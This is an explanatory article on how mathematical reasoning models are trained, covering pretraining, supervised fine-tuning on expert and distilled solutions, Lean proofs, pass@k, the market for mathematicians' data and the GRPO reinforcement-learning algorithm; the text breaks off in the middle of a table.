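# Expert human data before reinforcement learning in mathematical reasoning models

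## What the two training stages are

A mathematical reasoning model is a language model trained to work through mathematical problems step by step, either in ordinary prose or in a formal language that a computer can check. Many developers start with a model trained on a large amount of general text and train it first on solutions written by people who are good at mathematics. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems and receives a reward whenever a check shows that it has succeeded. This order goes back to AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, which learned from strong players' games before it improved by playing against itself. DeepMind's AlphaProof later applied it to mathematical proof. Researchers disagree about how much of the final skill comes from the experts' solutions and how much from reinforcement learning.

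A language model is a program that takes a piece of text and computes the probability of each possible next token, a short unit of text that is often a word or part of a word. To write, the model picks a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. The probabilities depend on millions or billions of adjustable numbers called parameters, and training a model means changing them. In pretraining, the first and largest phase, developers adjust the parameters until the model is good at predicting text from a very large collection. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (Chen and Jiang, 2026) describes such a collection as trillions of tokens from web pages, books, academic papers and computer code. Some developers finish pretraining with mid-training on a smaller, selected collection, such as mathematical text. The model after pretraining, including any mid-training, is called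 the base model.

### One problem from start to finish

The American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) is a competition for strong secondary-school students in which every answer is a whole number. One of its 2025 problems is to count the pairs of integers x and y, each from −100 to 100, that satisfy 12x² − xy − 6y² = 0.

One solution on AoPS Wiki's *2025 AIME I Problems/Problem 4*, a page where competition enthusiasts post their work, first factors the equation into (3x + 2y)(4x − 3y) = 0, so one of the factors must be zero. If 3x + 2y = 0, x is an even number from −66 to 66, which gives 67 pairs. If 4x − 3y = 0, x is a multiple of 3 from −75 to 75, which gives 51 pairs. Both cases include (0, 0), so the total is 67 + 51 − 1 = 117.

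Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, gave the same problem to Qwen3-4B-Base, a small base model from Alibaba, 16 times, and every attempt was wrong. The model could factor the equation and find both families of solutions, but it never checked whether they overlapped. Two attempts gave 118, and six gave 168, the most common answer.

Base models also have a more basic weakness, which is that they may continue a question instead of answering it. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, gave several base models 500 competition questions. They found that the Llama and DeepSeek models answered more often when the question was placed in a suitable template, a fixed text that might, for example, introduce a conversation between a user and an assistant. The output can still be odd. DeepSeek-V3-Base interrupted an answer about Pascal's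 triangle with "\*awkward silence\* Wait, I'm overthinking", which reads like a forum post.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) further trains a model on demonstrations, which are worked solutions or proofs for it to imitate. The wiki solution could serve as one. The developer gives the model the problem and adjusts the parameters so that each token of the human solution becomes more probable, given the problem and the tokens before it. *Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes this as imitation of expert behaviour. SFT uses no reward. After many such demonstrations, one would expect the model to answer the question, set out its cases and subtract the overlap more often, because the solutions it has imitated do so. That remains an expectation for this problem, because Zhang and colleagues gave their model no SFT and their counts therefore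 do not measure the effect of imitation alone.

The demonstrations used in supervised fine-tuning can come from another model instead of human experts. Training on a stronger model's outputs is called distillation, and when those outputs are written solutions, the procedure is the same as for human solutions. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026) describes a system for solving International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) problems, built on the Nemotron family of models. For its fine-tuning stage, another model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, wrote several proofs for each problem and revised them in response to a verifier's criticism.

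In reinforcement learning (RL), the model makes its own attempts, a scorer marks them, and training changes the parameters to make attempts with high marks more probable. A mark that comes from an automatic check is called a verifiable reward. For the problem above, the check gives one point if the final answer is 117 and zero otherwise. Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base this way on a large set of other problems, after which it solved the AIME problem in 15 of 16 attempts.

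To locate the difference, they also had the two models write jointly. The base model wrote the text, but wherever the two models' most probable next tokens differed, they used the RL model's token. The RL model supplied 84 of the 2,085 tokens in one such response. The response adds 51 pairs from one family to 67 from another and gets 118. At that point, the base model's most probable token was a mark that opens a new heading, and the RL model's was "Wait". The text that follows, most of it from the base model, checks for overlap, finds (0, 0) in both families and ends with 117.

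The word "Wait" does not improve reasoning by itself. When Zhang and colleagues used a fixed rule to insert it into the base model's text, the model's accuracy on 120 AIME problems fell from 10% to about 4.5%. In a jointly written response to a geometry problem, "Wait" introduced a sound doubt about an assumption, but the rest of the response kept the assumption and reached a wrong answer.

*An Analytical Model of Compute-limited Multistage Training Pipelines* (2026) describes a small experiment with both stages. It starts from OLMo-2 1B, a base model with about one billion parameters, and GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems with worked solutions. The researchers fine-tuned the model on 747 of the solutions, a tenth of the training set, for between 20 and 300 steps. They then ran 1,000 steps of RL on the other nine tenths, with eight attempts per problem and a reward only for a correct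 final answer. In a parallel run, they skipped fine-tuning and began RL from the base model. The difference between two such runs measures what fine-tuning on the solutions contributes, at least at this scale.

### Proofs that a computer can check

A program can compare a final number with an answer key, but a proof in ordinary prose is much harder to mark. Chen and Jiang give the example of a phrase like "it obviously follows", which may satisfy a human reader and which a machine can hardly verify. One way round the difficulty is Lean, a programming language in which people state theorems and write proofs, and whose software checks every step. Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) dates its introduction to 2013. The factoring step from the AIME problem takes two lines:

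```lean
example (x y : ℤ) : 12*x^2 - x*y - 6*y^2 = (3*x + 2*y) * (4*x - 3*y) := by
  ring
```

The upper line states that the equation holds for all integers x and y. The lower line is the proof, a single tactic, which is a command that builds a piece of proof automatically. Imperial College London's teaching page *ring* explains that this tactic proves algebraic identities of this kind. Lean's kernel, its small core program, then checks the finished proof. Changing the 4 to a 5 makes the equation false, and Lean reports an error.

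The `ring` tactic belongs to Mathlib, a large shared library of mathematics in Lean. Rothgang (2026), in *Introduction to Mathlib*, counts 285,000 theorems, 135,000 definitions and 770 contributors. Mathlib and Lean can supply both training stages, and AlphaProof used them for both. The library's human-written proofs serve as demonstrations, and the reward depends on whether Lean accepts a new proof. Lean only checks a proof against its formal statement, so people still have to review whether the statement and its definitions express what was meant, as Rothgang points out. Lean can check mathematics far beyond school algebra. OpenAI fully formalized its September 2026 solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the Millennium problems, in Lean, as Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026) reported.

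### Pass@1 and pass@k

A model picks its tokens partly by chance, so it may solve a problem on one attempt and fail on the next. Pass@1 is accuracy, the share of problems the model solves in a single attempt. Pass@k is the share it solves at least once in k attempts.

Take a single problem, and suppose that the model solves it with probability p on each attempt, independently of the others. One attempt fails with probability 1 − p, and all k fail with probability (1 − p)^k. Therefore

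pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

For p = 0.01 the results are:

| Attempts (k) | Calculation | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 − 0.99 | 1% |
| 16 | 1 − 0.99^16 | about 15% |
| 256 | 1 − 0.99^256 | about 92% |

A model that almost always fails a problem on a single attempt can therefore be very likely to solve it at least once in 256 attempts. Sixteen failures in a row are also weak evidence that a model can't solve a problem, because a model with a 1% chance of success per attempt would fail all sixteen about 85% of the time. The base model's score of 0 out of 16 on the AIME problem thus doesn't rule out that it could already produce a correct solution.

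The formula holds for one problem at a time. Over the 120 AIME problems, Zhang and colleagues measured a pass@1 of 10.26% for the base model in a larger run. If the model had that chance of solving every problem, pass@16 would be about 82%, but the measured figure was 31%. The problems differ greatly in difficulty, and extra attempts help little on the ones the model almost never solves.

Researchers usually estimate pass@k with the method in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021). They draw n attempts at a problem, with n at least as large as k, and count the c correct ones. The estimate is 1 − C(n − c, k)/C(n, k), where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. This is the share of all possible choices of k attempts that contain at least one correct attempt. Chen and colleagues showed that putting the observed success rate into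 the simpler formula above gives a biased estimate. They also noted that pass@k scores a model as if an all-knowing judge had picked its best attempt. Such a judge exists for proofs in Lean, but a high pass@256 is much less useful to someone with 256 conflicting answers and no answer key.

### The claim and its three questions

The claim to be tested is that expert data makes a model competent and that reinforcement learning (RL) then takes it past human level. Several accounts instead credit pretraining or RL with the competence. Chen and Jiang write that demonstrations give a model no new reasoning ability and only make explicit what was implicit after pretraining. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025), a textbook, likewise describes fine-tuning as a way to activate knowledge from pretraining. According to *ZGCM-1* (2026), which describes an open model for mathematics and search,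 supervised fine-tuning establishes "response modes" and the gains in capability come from RL. If these accounts are right, demonstrations mostly teach a model a way of answering. However, these accounts are only descriptions, and experiments are needed to decide between them and the claim.

The seed is the expert data that a model receives before RL begins. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which the Chinese company DeepSeek trained by RL directly from a base model, improved a great deal without fine-tuning on demonstrations, and so did the RL model of Zhang and colleagues. But Liu and colleagues observe that a model has no signal to learn from if it cannot produce even one correct attempt. The question is then where the first correct attempts come from, and whether demonstrations are the only practical source of them on hard problems.

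**Does RL add ability or only reliability?** RL can make a model far more useful just by raising its success rate on problems it could already solve, for example from 1% to 90%. This is known as sharpening. In the larger run by Zhang and colleagues, RL nearly doubled pass@1, from 10.26% to 19.77%, but at 256 attempts the base model did about as well, with 61.64% against 61.40%. *RL Squeezes, SFT Expands* (2025) similarly reports that RL reduced the number of distinct wrong solution paths, while supervised fine-tuning increased the number of correct ones. *AceReason-Nemotron* (2025) reports some evidence that RL adds ability. After RL, a model solved three AIME 2024 problems that the distilled model it started from had never solved. However, three problems are not many, and the distilled model might have solved them with more attempts.

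Other factors could also explain the final performance. A stronger model may have written the demonstrations, or the finished system may get more attempts or more computing time per problem. The prompt template can also matter. Liu and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a base model, solved 69% of a standard set of 500 problems when it received the bare question, and none when the question came inside DeepSeek's template. An RL run that starts from an unsuitable template can therefore show a huge gain, much of which only restores performance that the template had suppressed. They also found that additional pretraining on mathematics raised the level that a small Llama model could reach through RL, an effect that a comparison of only the later stages would miss.

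All three answers depend on what "human data" means. It can mean pretraining text, demonstrations, problem statements, or the grades that people give to a model's attempts. The RL model of Zhang and colleagues was fine-tuned without demonstrations, but its training still used pretraining text and a large set of problems with known answers. Pretraining may also include demonstrations. Liu and colleagues suspect that the Qwen2.5 models were pretrained on questions joined to their answers, which would mean that these base models had in effect already been through some supervised fine-tuning.

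A model can also learn language from fine-tuning instead of pretraining. *Post-training is (Massive) Supervised Learning* (2026) reports that a 14-billion-parameter mathematical model with no language pretraining wrote coherent reasoning for an AIME problem. Its command of language must have come from the fine-tuning examples. A model can therefore do without one kind of human data when another kind teaches the same skills, and a model described as "trained without human data" may have used no human demonstrations but still relied on human data elsewhere in its training.

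## What specialists supply and how a model imitates it

Most of the data people supply to a mathematical model takes forms other than demonstrations, and developers use each kind of human data at a different point in training.

| What people supply | Where it usually enters |
|---|---|
| Mathematical text and papers | Pretraining and mid-training |
| Formal libraries such as Mathlib | Pretraining, or supervised fine-tuning on the library's proofs |
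| Worked solutions | Supervised fine-tuning, and increasingly mid-training |
| Written-out reasoning, with the motives and checks that a finished solution omits | The same stages as worked solutions |
| Problems with answers | Reinforcement learning, or as prompts for which another model writes solutions |
| Grades for a model's attempts | Reinforcement learning, often through an automatic grader |

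### From papers to problem sets

Mathematical text is the largest of these contributions. In 2022, researchers at Google made Minerva by further pretraining PaLM, a general language model, on about 38.5 billion tokens of mathematics, 17.5 billion from web pages and 21 billion from research papers. They kept the formulas, which the usual clean-up of web pages removes. Minerva was trained without reinforcement learning, and its largest version solved about a third of the school competition problems in the MATH dataset.

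The DeepSeekMath corpus of 2024 was about three times as large, at 120 billion tokens, and came entirely from the public web. DeepSeek's researchers trained a classifier to recognise mathematical pages, used it to collect more of them, hand-labelled the parts of websites it had missed, and trained it again. They also trained small models on research papers alone and found almost no benefit. This may be because papers report results and leave out most of the working. The researchers cautioned that papers might still help larger models or work better when combined with other data.

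Current practice looks different, at least where developers publish it. *K2-Horizon* (2026) describes six open models from the Institute of Foundation Models at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, four of them pretrained on the same 22 trillion tokens. The corpus includes mathematical web pages, among them a selected set of 133 billion tokens, but other models wrote most of its mathematics. The team gathered about 250 million problems, over 80% of them generated by programs, and had Qwen3-32B and GPT-OSS-120B write solutions totaling more than 1.2 trillion tokens. GPT-OSS-120B then turned Qwen's solutions into study guides and dialogues, which added about two trillion more. The number of problems is a poor guide to how much mathematics a set contains. For example, questions about whether a large number is prime, or what its prime factors are, made up only 4% of the set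 but accounted for 70% of the GPT-OSS solutions that ran past the length limit.

Worked solutions by people are much scarcer. For GSM8K, OpenAI paid freelancers in 2021 to write about 8,500 word problems with solutions. NuminaMath, a popular public collection, has about 860,000 problems with solutions, according to *Mind the Gap* (2025). They range from Chinese high-school exercises to olympiad problems, according to *Diversity in Large Language Models under Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026). Mathlib has 285,000 theorems, fewer than NuminaMath has problems, but each has a proof that Lean accepts.

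Written-out reasoning is harder to find, because mathematicians seldom publish their false starts or explain why they tried a particular step. *HintMR* (2026) describes one attempt to supply this missing reasoning. Its researchers took problems from NuminaMath and generated by machine an ordered series of hints for each, which guide the solver without giving away the answer. Human experts then checked and rewrote the hints, so it would be misleading to class them as purely machine-generated or purely human.

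Problems with answers are easier to collect, and a single problem can yield many solutions. *Nemotron-Math* (Du, Toshniwal and colleagues, 2025) combined 85,000 problems from the AoPS competition community with 262,000 from StackExchange, a question-and-answer site. GPT-OSS-120B produced 7.5 million solutions to them, or more than 20 per problem. Grades take the most work because someone has to read each attempt. OpenAI's PRM800K (2023) contains about 800,000 human grades for individual steps in model-written solutions.

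### Who writes the "expert" solutions

Research papers on fine-tuning often refer to expert demonstrations or expert trajectories (solutions with all their intermediate steps), but the expert is usually another model. In *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models*, Yu, Guo and colleagues (2026) define supervised fine-tuning in terms of expert demonstrations, then describe early work on reasoning as typically relying on distillation or automated generation. Jiang and colleagues also begin with "expert-written demonstrations" and later note that larger models typically generate the step-by-step examples.

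*AgentMath* (2025), a representative case, pooled problems from three public collections, used a model to rate their difficulty, and kept 392,000 of the harder ones. DeepSeek-R1 then wrote the solutions, and 346,000 remained after the researchers removed those with wrong answers. In *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold*, people wrote the 15,879 competition problems that the pipeline started with, and models wrote all the proofs, revisions and verdicts in the resulting 414,890 training examples.

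Neither system can show what human-written solutions contribute, because the solutions came from models whose own skill may go back to people. In Reboot's *Training large language models on my loved ones' data*, an engineer who trains such models, and whose father and close friend both write training data for pay, puts their work "at the root of this genealogy". The description is fair, but the human share is very hard to measure. A solution distilled from DeepSeek-R1 carries traces of the model's pretraining text and of its reinforcement learning, and no one can separate them by reading the solution.

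### Mathematicians for hire

Much less is public about the data that companies commission, so the published collections may understate the human contribution. The best evidence is job advertisements, which show what companies want and what they offer to pay, but not which work ends up in which model.

Many of the advertisements come from Mercor, a San Francisco company that finds specialists for AI laboratories. One of them, *Mathematics Research Collaborator (Part-time)*, offers $80 to $110 an hour for up to 20 hours a week. Applicants should meet several of its criteria, which include first-author papers in journals such as *Annals of Mathematics*, a doctorate from a top-20 institution and major fellowships. People early in their careers can offer an olympiad medal instead. The work would be to write hard problems, review papers and look for errors in model-written proofs that a working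 mathematician would catch at once.

Mercor's *Mathematics Expert* listing is for a standing pool rather than a single job. Most contracts in the field have paid $40 to $75 an hour, and typical tasks are writing a problem with its solution and reference answer or grading a proof step by step. Of the company's mathematical listings, *Mathematicians*, at $53 to $74 an hour, is the most direct request for demonstrations. Its duties include writing proofs and walkthroughs that teach a model to solve problems step by step. Judging by these listings, laboratories pay mathematicians at least as much for problems and grades, which serve reinforcement learning, as for solutions for a model to imitate.

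Recruiters approach mathematicians directly. In *Invitation to Apply*, Rosenberg (2025) forwarded an email from Mercor to a University of Maryland mailing list. The email praised a recent paper and offered $60 to $80 an hour. To join Mercor's pool, a mathematician submits a résumé and takes an AI interview of about 20 minutes. USC Viterbi's *Handshake Opportunity* (2026) passed on a request for professors and postdoctoral researchers in science and engineering to judge how well a model summarises their own publications. xAI has recruited without an intermediary, and in *Tutor* it asks specialists in competition mathematics to choose or create complex problems.

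There is a smaller market for formal proofs. Ericson (2025), in *Piecework jobs creating Lean 4 training corpora for LLMs*, told other Lean users that two separate efforts had sought examples of English problems translated into Lean proofs. An earlier offer, for tasks in the previous version of Lean, paid £20 to £25 an hour through the research platform Prolific. The offer surprised a mathematics blogger who had just concluded that "nobody is going to pay mathematicians" for such work (*A Mathematics AI Factory?*).

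Pay varies widely even for people with similar training. Mercor has offered as little as $20 to $30 an hour for mathematical work by PhD holders, doctoral candidates and exceptional master's graduates. Pay varies even more across the wider market, which is mostly not mathematical. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) reports that rate for civil rights attorneys, while Australia's ADM+S Centre found general data workers who earned A$6 a day or less. According to The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026), Mercor pays 30,000 contractors more than $4 million a day in total. That averages roughly $130 each, so the highest advertised rates can't be typical of a full day's work.

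Quality checks depend on the form of the data. Lean can check a formal proof. A second person can independently solve a problem with a numerical answer, as workers did for GSM8K, and the organisers can repair or drop the problem if the answers disagree. Another expert has to judge prose solutions and grades, and the public evidence on this comes from general chatbot work rather than mathematics.

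Cox (2026), in *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, reported on September 22 that companies working for OpenAI had dismissed multiple contractors for using AI to do their work. An internal document tells reviewers to judge the overall pattern of a contractor's work and not to use AI-detection software, because it is unreliable. Signs of AI use include repeated words, punctuation typical of AI and suspiciously fast completion. Reviewers must not tell contractors what made them suspicious, since that would make AI use easier to hide. Mercor told Cox that its contracts prohibit the use of language models and that it immediately removes anyone it finds using one. A contractor who had worked for various AI companies admitted to choosing ratings at random or deliberately picking the worst response.

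Cox's sources don't establish how common any of this is, and none of them describes mathematical work. Still, it is a concern for anyone comparing human data with distilled data, because data that a company bought as human work may contain model-written solutions. The comparison would then partly be between one model and another. Contractors are probably strongly tempted to use models in mathematics, where a good model can produce in a minute a proof that would take them several paid hours.

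### Supervised fine-tuning on three tokens

Whoever wrote a demonstration, the training procedure is the same. Let p₁, p₂ and so on up to pₙ be the probabilities that the model gives to the solution's tokens, each computed from the problem and the tokens before it. The loss, the number that training tries to make small, is

L = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ).

The lower a token's probability, the more it adds to the loss L, and a token with probability 1 adds nothing. Because a sum of logarithms is the logarithm of the product, L is also the negative logarithm of the probability that the model would write exactly this solution.

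The human solution to the AIME counting problem, for example, adds 67 pairs to 51 and subtracts 1 for the pair that appears in both families. Suppose the model has the text up to "67 + 51", and the demonstration continues with the tokens "−", "1" and "=". The model gives "−" a probability of only 0.2 and "=" a probability of 0.7. Choosing "=" would lead to the wrong total of 118. Once the minus sign is there, the model gives the other two tokens high probabilities.

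| Token | Probability before | Loss before | Probability after | Loss after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| − | 0.20 | 1.61 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.11 | 0.92 | 0.09 |
| = | 0.80 | 0.22 | 0.86 | 0.15 |
| All three | 0.14 | 1.94 | 0.40 | 0.93 |

The model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, then converts the scores to probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing each result by the total. To reduce the loss, training raises the score of the demonstration's token in proportion to 1 − p, where p is that token's probability, and lowers every other score in proportion to that token's own probability. At the first position, the score of "−" therefore rises by 0.8 and that of "=" falls by 0.7. At the second position, the score of "1" rises by only 0.1 because the model already gave it a probability of 0.9. Most of the learning therefore happens at the first position, where the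 model gave "=" a higher probability than the human solver's "−". The table applies this rule once, at full strength, and treats the remaining tokens at each position as a single token.

Real updates are much smaller. *Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words* (2026), a study of distillation, used batches of 128 demonstrations and a learning rate, the factor that scales each update, of 0.00001. Training also changes the scores only indirectly, by adjusting the model's parameters, which produce the scores for every other text too. Training on demonstrations with overlapping cases can therefore help the model solve a counting problem that no demonstration covers, but it can also damage an ability that the demonstrations don't involve.

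Developers also choose which tokens to include in the loss. They usually include only the solution, not the problem statement, because the aim is to produce solutions. *Closing the Loop* (2026) describes this choice even in mid-training, where the loss covered only the response tokens. *Safety Mid-Training* (2026) included every token, even those in the user's messages. One method in the survey by Yu and colleagues includes only the final answer, so that a long chain of reasoning doesn't outweigh it. Under that method, the minus sign in the example would add nothing to the loss.

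### What imitation can teach

In principle, a demonstration can teach anything that shows in its text. The most obvious lessons are about notation, such as how to set out cases or write valid Lean. Solutions also show methods, such as factoring the equation first and counting each family separately in the AIME example. They can show habits too. If many demonstrations include the question of whether two cases overlap, training makes the model more likely to generate that question wherever the text resembles those passages.

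The largest *K2-Horizon* model averaged 92.5% on the AIME 2026 after the last stage of mid-training and before any reinforcement learning, up from 81.3% after the first mid-training stage. Next-token prediction alone produced these results, but much of the mathematical training data came from Qwen3-32B and GPT-OSS-120B, whose developers had trained them with reinforcement learning. The scores are strong evidence that imitation can pass a skill from one model to another, but they don't show how the skill first arose.

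Recovering from a mistake is harder to demonstrate, because a polished solution contains no mistakes. The *K2-Horizon* team tried to produce examples of recovery by having one copy of GPT-OSS-120B tutor another. The tutor had the answer and was meant to point towards errors without correcting them. This produced 8.1 million dialogues, but the tutor accepted the student's first attempt in roughly 50–80% of them, even though the team had picked hard problems. The team also did not check whether the longer dialogues contained real mistakes or only correct attempts that the tutor wrongly rejected.

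*An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* addresses the same difficulty through its mix of training examples. Its fine-tuning set contains 58,543 examples of writing a proof, 67,971 of revising one in response to criticism, and 236,360 of judging whether a proof is sound. More than half of the examples teach the model to grade proofs. Human contractors who grade proofs and explain the gaps could supply such examples, but ordinary textbooks and papers contain very few.

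### Where imitation goes wrong

During fine-tuning, the model always continues an expert's text. When it solves a problem by itself, it continues its own text, and one bad step can lead to a situation that no demonstration covered. Yu and colleagues call this exposure bias. Jiang and colleagues connect it to behaviour cloning, an older method that teaches a machine to copy an expert's actions, where small errors are known to compound.

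A simple calculation shows how much mistakes can compound. Suppose a solution has 100 steps and the model gets 1% of steps wrong when all earlier steps are correct. If it recovered immediately from each mistake, it would make one error per solution on average. If every step after a mistake were also wrong, an average of 37 steps would be wrong, and only 37% of solutions would have no errors. Real models fall between these cases, since they sometimes notice a mistake and go back. But mathematics is closer to the second case than most writing is, because valid reasoning from a false line doesn't prove the result.

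A more basic limitation is that the loss measures resemblance to the demonstration. If the human solver had forgotten the overlap and written "= 118", training would have made the wrong total more probable. The loss also gives no credit for a correct solution by a different route, because every departure from the given wording adds to it. Nothing in the formula forces the model to learn the reasoning behind the tokens, although Yu and colleagues write that fitting long reasoning "compels the model to internalize intrinsic causal structures" instead of surface patterns. Understanding the argument may well be the best way to predict it, but the loss doesn't guarantee understanding, because it accepts any other way of predicting the same tokens.

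The *K2-Horizon* team knew about this limitation but chose not to check the solutions in their pretraining data against reference answers. They reasoned that an error such as "2 + 2 = 5" spoils only one of the predictions a model learns from in a document, while discarding the document would lose thousands of good ones. This argument is convincing for scattered errors, and the models' benchmark results suggest that the policy did no great harm. It is less convincing for a mistake that many solutions share. If half of the demonstrations omit the check for overlap, the errors don't cancel out, and the model learns to omit it too.

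A solution's value for training depends on more than its correctness. Yu and colleagues cite work by Chandra and colleagues in which solutions paraphrased by a language model, some of them containing errors, could be better training material than manually constructed ones. A likely explanation is that human solutions may contain wording and leaps in reasoning to which the model assigns very low probability, and training on such text can damage what the model already does well.

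Some researchers therefore now train the model on solutions it wrote itself, instead of having it copy the human solution word for word. They first let the model attempt each problem and keep its solution if it is correct. Otherwise, they show it the reference solution and have it write a version in its own words. *Mind the Gap* did this with about 48,000 NuminaMath problems, drawing ten candidates from the model at each stage. The expert's solution is still essential on problems the model couldn't solve, but it serves as a guide for the model's rewrite rather than as the text to imitate.

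### Can a model exceed the people it imitates?

In practice, there are several ways for a model that learns from expert data to surpass the experts without reinforcement learning. The familiar objection that a model can never overtake an expert it only copies is true of a perfect copy of a single expert, which would succeed and fail on the same problems at the same rates.

The simplest way for a model to surpass its teacher is to copy only the teacher's good work. *AgentMath* kept about 88% of the problems for which DeepSeek-R1 wrote solutions and dropped the rest because the answers were wrong, so the student learned from a better record than the teacher's actual one. Human experts filter their work in a similar way when they publish. A printed proof may follow weeks of failed attempts, and a model that could reliably write such proofs on the first try would already do better than their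 authors normally do.

Pooling many experts can help even without a filter. Suppose that ten people answer the AIME problem. Four of them get 117, and the other six give six different wrong answers, so a typical member of the group is right 40% of the time. A model that has learned these proportions matches that rate if it answers at random according to them, but it is right every time if it always gives its most probable answer. The 2024 paper *Transcendence* demonstrated this effect in chess. A model trained only on games by players rated up to 1000 played at a level of about 1500 when it was made to favour its most probable moves. Training on games by players rated up to 1500 gave no such gain, which the paper attributed to a lack of diversity in the data.

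This works only if the mistakes differ. Qwen3-4B-Base's most common answer to the AIME problem was 168, which was wrong, so a vote among its attempts would have selected the wrong answer. Experts who learned from the same textbooks may also make the same mistakes.

A developer can also take many attempts from one model and combine them. Minerva's largest version, which had only learned to predict text, solved 33.6% of the MATH problems with one attempt each, and 50.3% when the researchers took the most common answer from many attempts. Combining different models can help more than repeating attempts with one. In *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold*, a second version of the model solved problems that the first could not, whereas doubling the attempts of a single version added little. Proofs have no final answer to vote on, so that system used models as judges. At the 2026 olympiad, these judges gave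 its proofs about 32 points, while the official graders gave 30. The whole difference came from two proofs that the official graders gave one point each.

These comparisons are not entirely fair to the human experts, because a person who could make 64 independent attempts or consult nine colleagues would also do better than a typical expert working alone. A model that uses voting to beat one person's single attempt may still do worse than the group whose work it learned from.

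Breadth is a more solid advantage. A specialist in geometry and a specialist in number theory may each do poorly in the other's field, and a model that imitates both moderately well can outscore either of them on an exam that covers both. It may even solve a problem that requires both subjects and that neither specialist could solve alone. But the imitation loss does not favour combinations that work over those that don't. Nor does a vote correct a mistake that every expert makes. If all ten miss the overlap, they all give the same wrong answer, 118.

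## How reinforcement learning works and why it needs a competent start

Reinforcement learning (RL) can correct a mistake that every expert makes. If the correct answer to the AIME problem is 117 but every demonstration ends in 118, RL still rewards attempts that end in 117 and makes them more frequent. This works only if the model writes 117 at least occasionally. How often it must do so depends on how the training algorithm uses rewards to change the parameters.

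### One training step of GRPO

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) is a common RL algorithm for mathematical reasoning models. DeepSeek's researchers introduced it in *DeepSeekMath* (2024) and later used it for DeepSeek-R1. A training step has four parts.

1. The model writes a group of attempts at the same problem.
2. A check gives each attempt a reward, here 1 or 0.
3. The algorithm computes each attempt's advantage, which is its reward minus the group's mean reward, divided by the group's standard deviation.
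4. The algorithm changes the parameters so that the tokens of attempts with a positive advantage become more probable and those of attempts with a negative advantage less probable.

Suppose that one of 16 attempts at the AIME counting problem ends in 117. The mean reward is 1/16, or 0.0625, and the standard deviation is √(0.0625 × 0.9375), or about 0.242. The successful attempt gets an advantage of 0.9375/0.242, about 3.87, and each of the others gets −0.0625/0.242, about −0.26. (Software that divides by 15 instead of 16 when it computes the standard deviation gives 3.75 and −0.25.)

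| Successes in 16 attempts | Advantage of a success | Advantage of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none to reward | 0 |
| 1 | 3.87 | −0.26 |
| 4 | 1.73 | −0.58 |
| 8 | 1.00 | −1.00 |
| 15 | 0.26 | −3.87 |
| 16 | 0 | none to penalise |

A rare success therefore changes the model much more than a common one. Earlier algorithms compared each attempt's score with a prediction from a second model, often about as large as the first, which developers had to train alongside it. GRPO uses the group's mean score instead, so it doesn't need the second model.

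The update resembles supervised fine-tuning (SFT). *DeepSeekMath* expresses both with one formula, in which each token has a weight of 1 in a demonstration and a weight that depends on the reward in an attempt. In the earlier example, where the model gives the minus sign a probability of 0.2, imitation raises that token's score in proportion to 0.8. The lone successful attempt raises it in proportion to 3.87 × 0.8, or about 3.1, before the algorithm averages over the group. RL also avoids exposure bias, because the model practises on its own text.

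When the reward depends only on the final answer, however, every token in an attempt gets the same advantage. Training therefore makes a pointless detour more probable if the attempt succeeds, and a correct factoring step less probable if the attempt fails. Only a comparison over many attempts can separate the useful steps from the accidental ones.

### Clipping and the penalty for drift

The full objective adds two safeguards. For token t of attempt i, let ρ be the token's current probability divided by its probability at the time the model wrote the attempt. With A for the advantage, GRPO maximises the average of

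min[ρᵢₜ Aᵢ, clip(ρᵢₜ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) Aᵢ] − β Dᵢₜ,

first over the tokens of each attempt and then over the attempts in the group. The clip function leaves ρ alone inside the range from 1 − ε to 1 + ε and otherwise replaces it with the nearer end of the range. With ε = 0.2, a token in a successful attempt brings no further gain once its probability has risen by 20%, and a token in a failed attempt brings none once its probability has fallen by 20%. A single lucky attempt therefore can't change the model too far.

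Clipping matters only when one batch of attempts serves several updates. *DeepSeekMath* made one update per batch, so ρ was always 1. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) split 8,192 attempts into 16 parts and updated the model after each. It set ε to 10 in the first RL stage, which let a token become eleven times as probable before clipping began. The paper reports that a lower ε can discard the learning signal from many tokens, while a higher one can make training unstable.

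The last term is an optional penalty for drifting away from a reference model, usually the one that RL started from. If r is the reference model's probability for a token divided by the current model's, then

D = r − ln r − 1.

This is zero if the probability hasn't changed, about 0.19 if it has doubled and 0.31 if it has halved. The factor β controls how heavily training penalizes drift. *DeepSeekMath* set it to 0.04. *DeepSeek-R1* used only 0.001 and also replaced the reference model with the current one every 400 steps. *AgentMath* and *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025) both drop the penalty to encourage exploration. A strong penalty makes the starting model matter more because it keeps the trained model's behavior close to the starting model's.

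### Why an all-failed group teaches nothing

If all 16 attempts fail, each reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero. The standard deviation is also zero, so *AgentMath* adds a small constant to the denominator to avoid dividing zero by zero. The drift penalty, if there is one, can only pull the model back towards the reference. All 16 of Qwen3-4B-Base's attempts at the AIME problem were wrong, so RL on them would have given the model no credit for the parts of the solution it got right.

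*DeepSeek-R1* used 16 attempts per problem and 32 problems per training step. If each attempt at a problem succeeds with probability p, the chance that at least one of the 16 succeeds, called pass@16, is 1 − (1 − p)^16.

| Success rate p | Chance of a success in 16 attempts | Average number of groups with a success, out of 32 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.16% | 0.05 |
| 0.01 | 15% | 4.8 |
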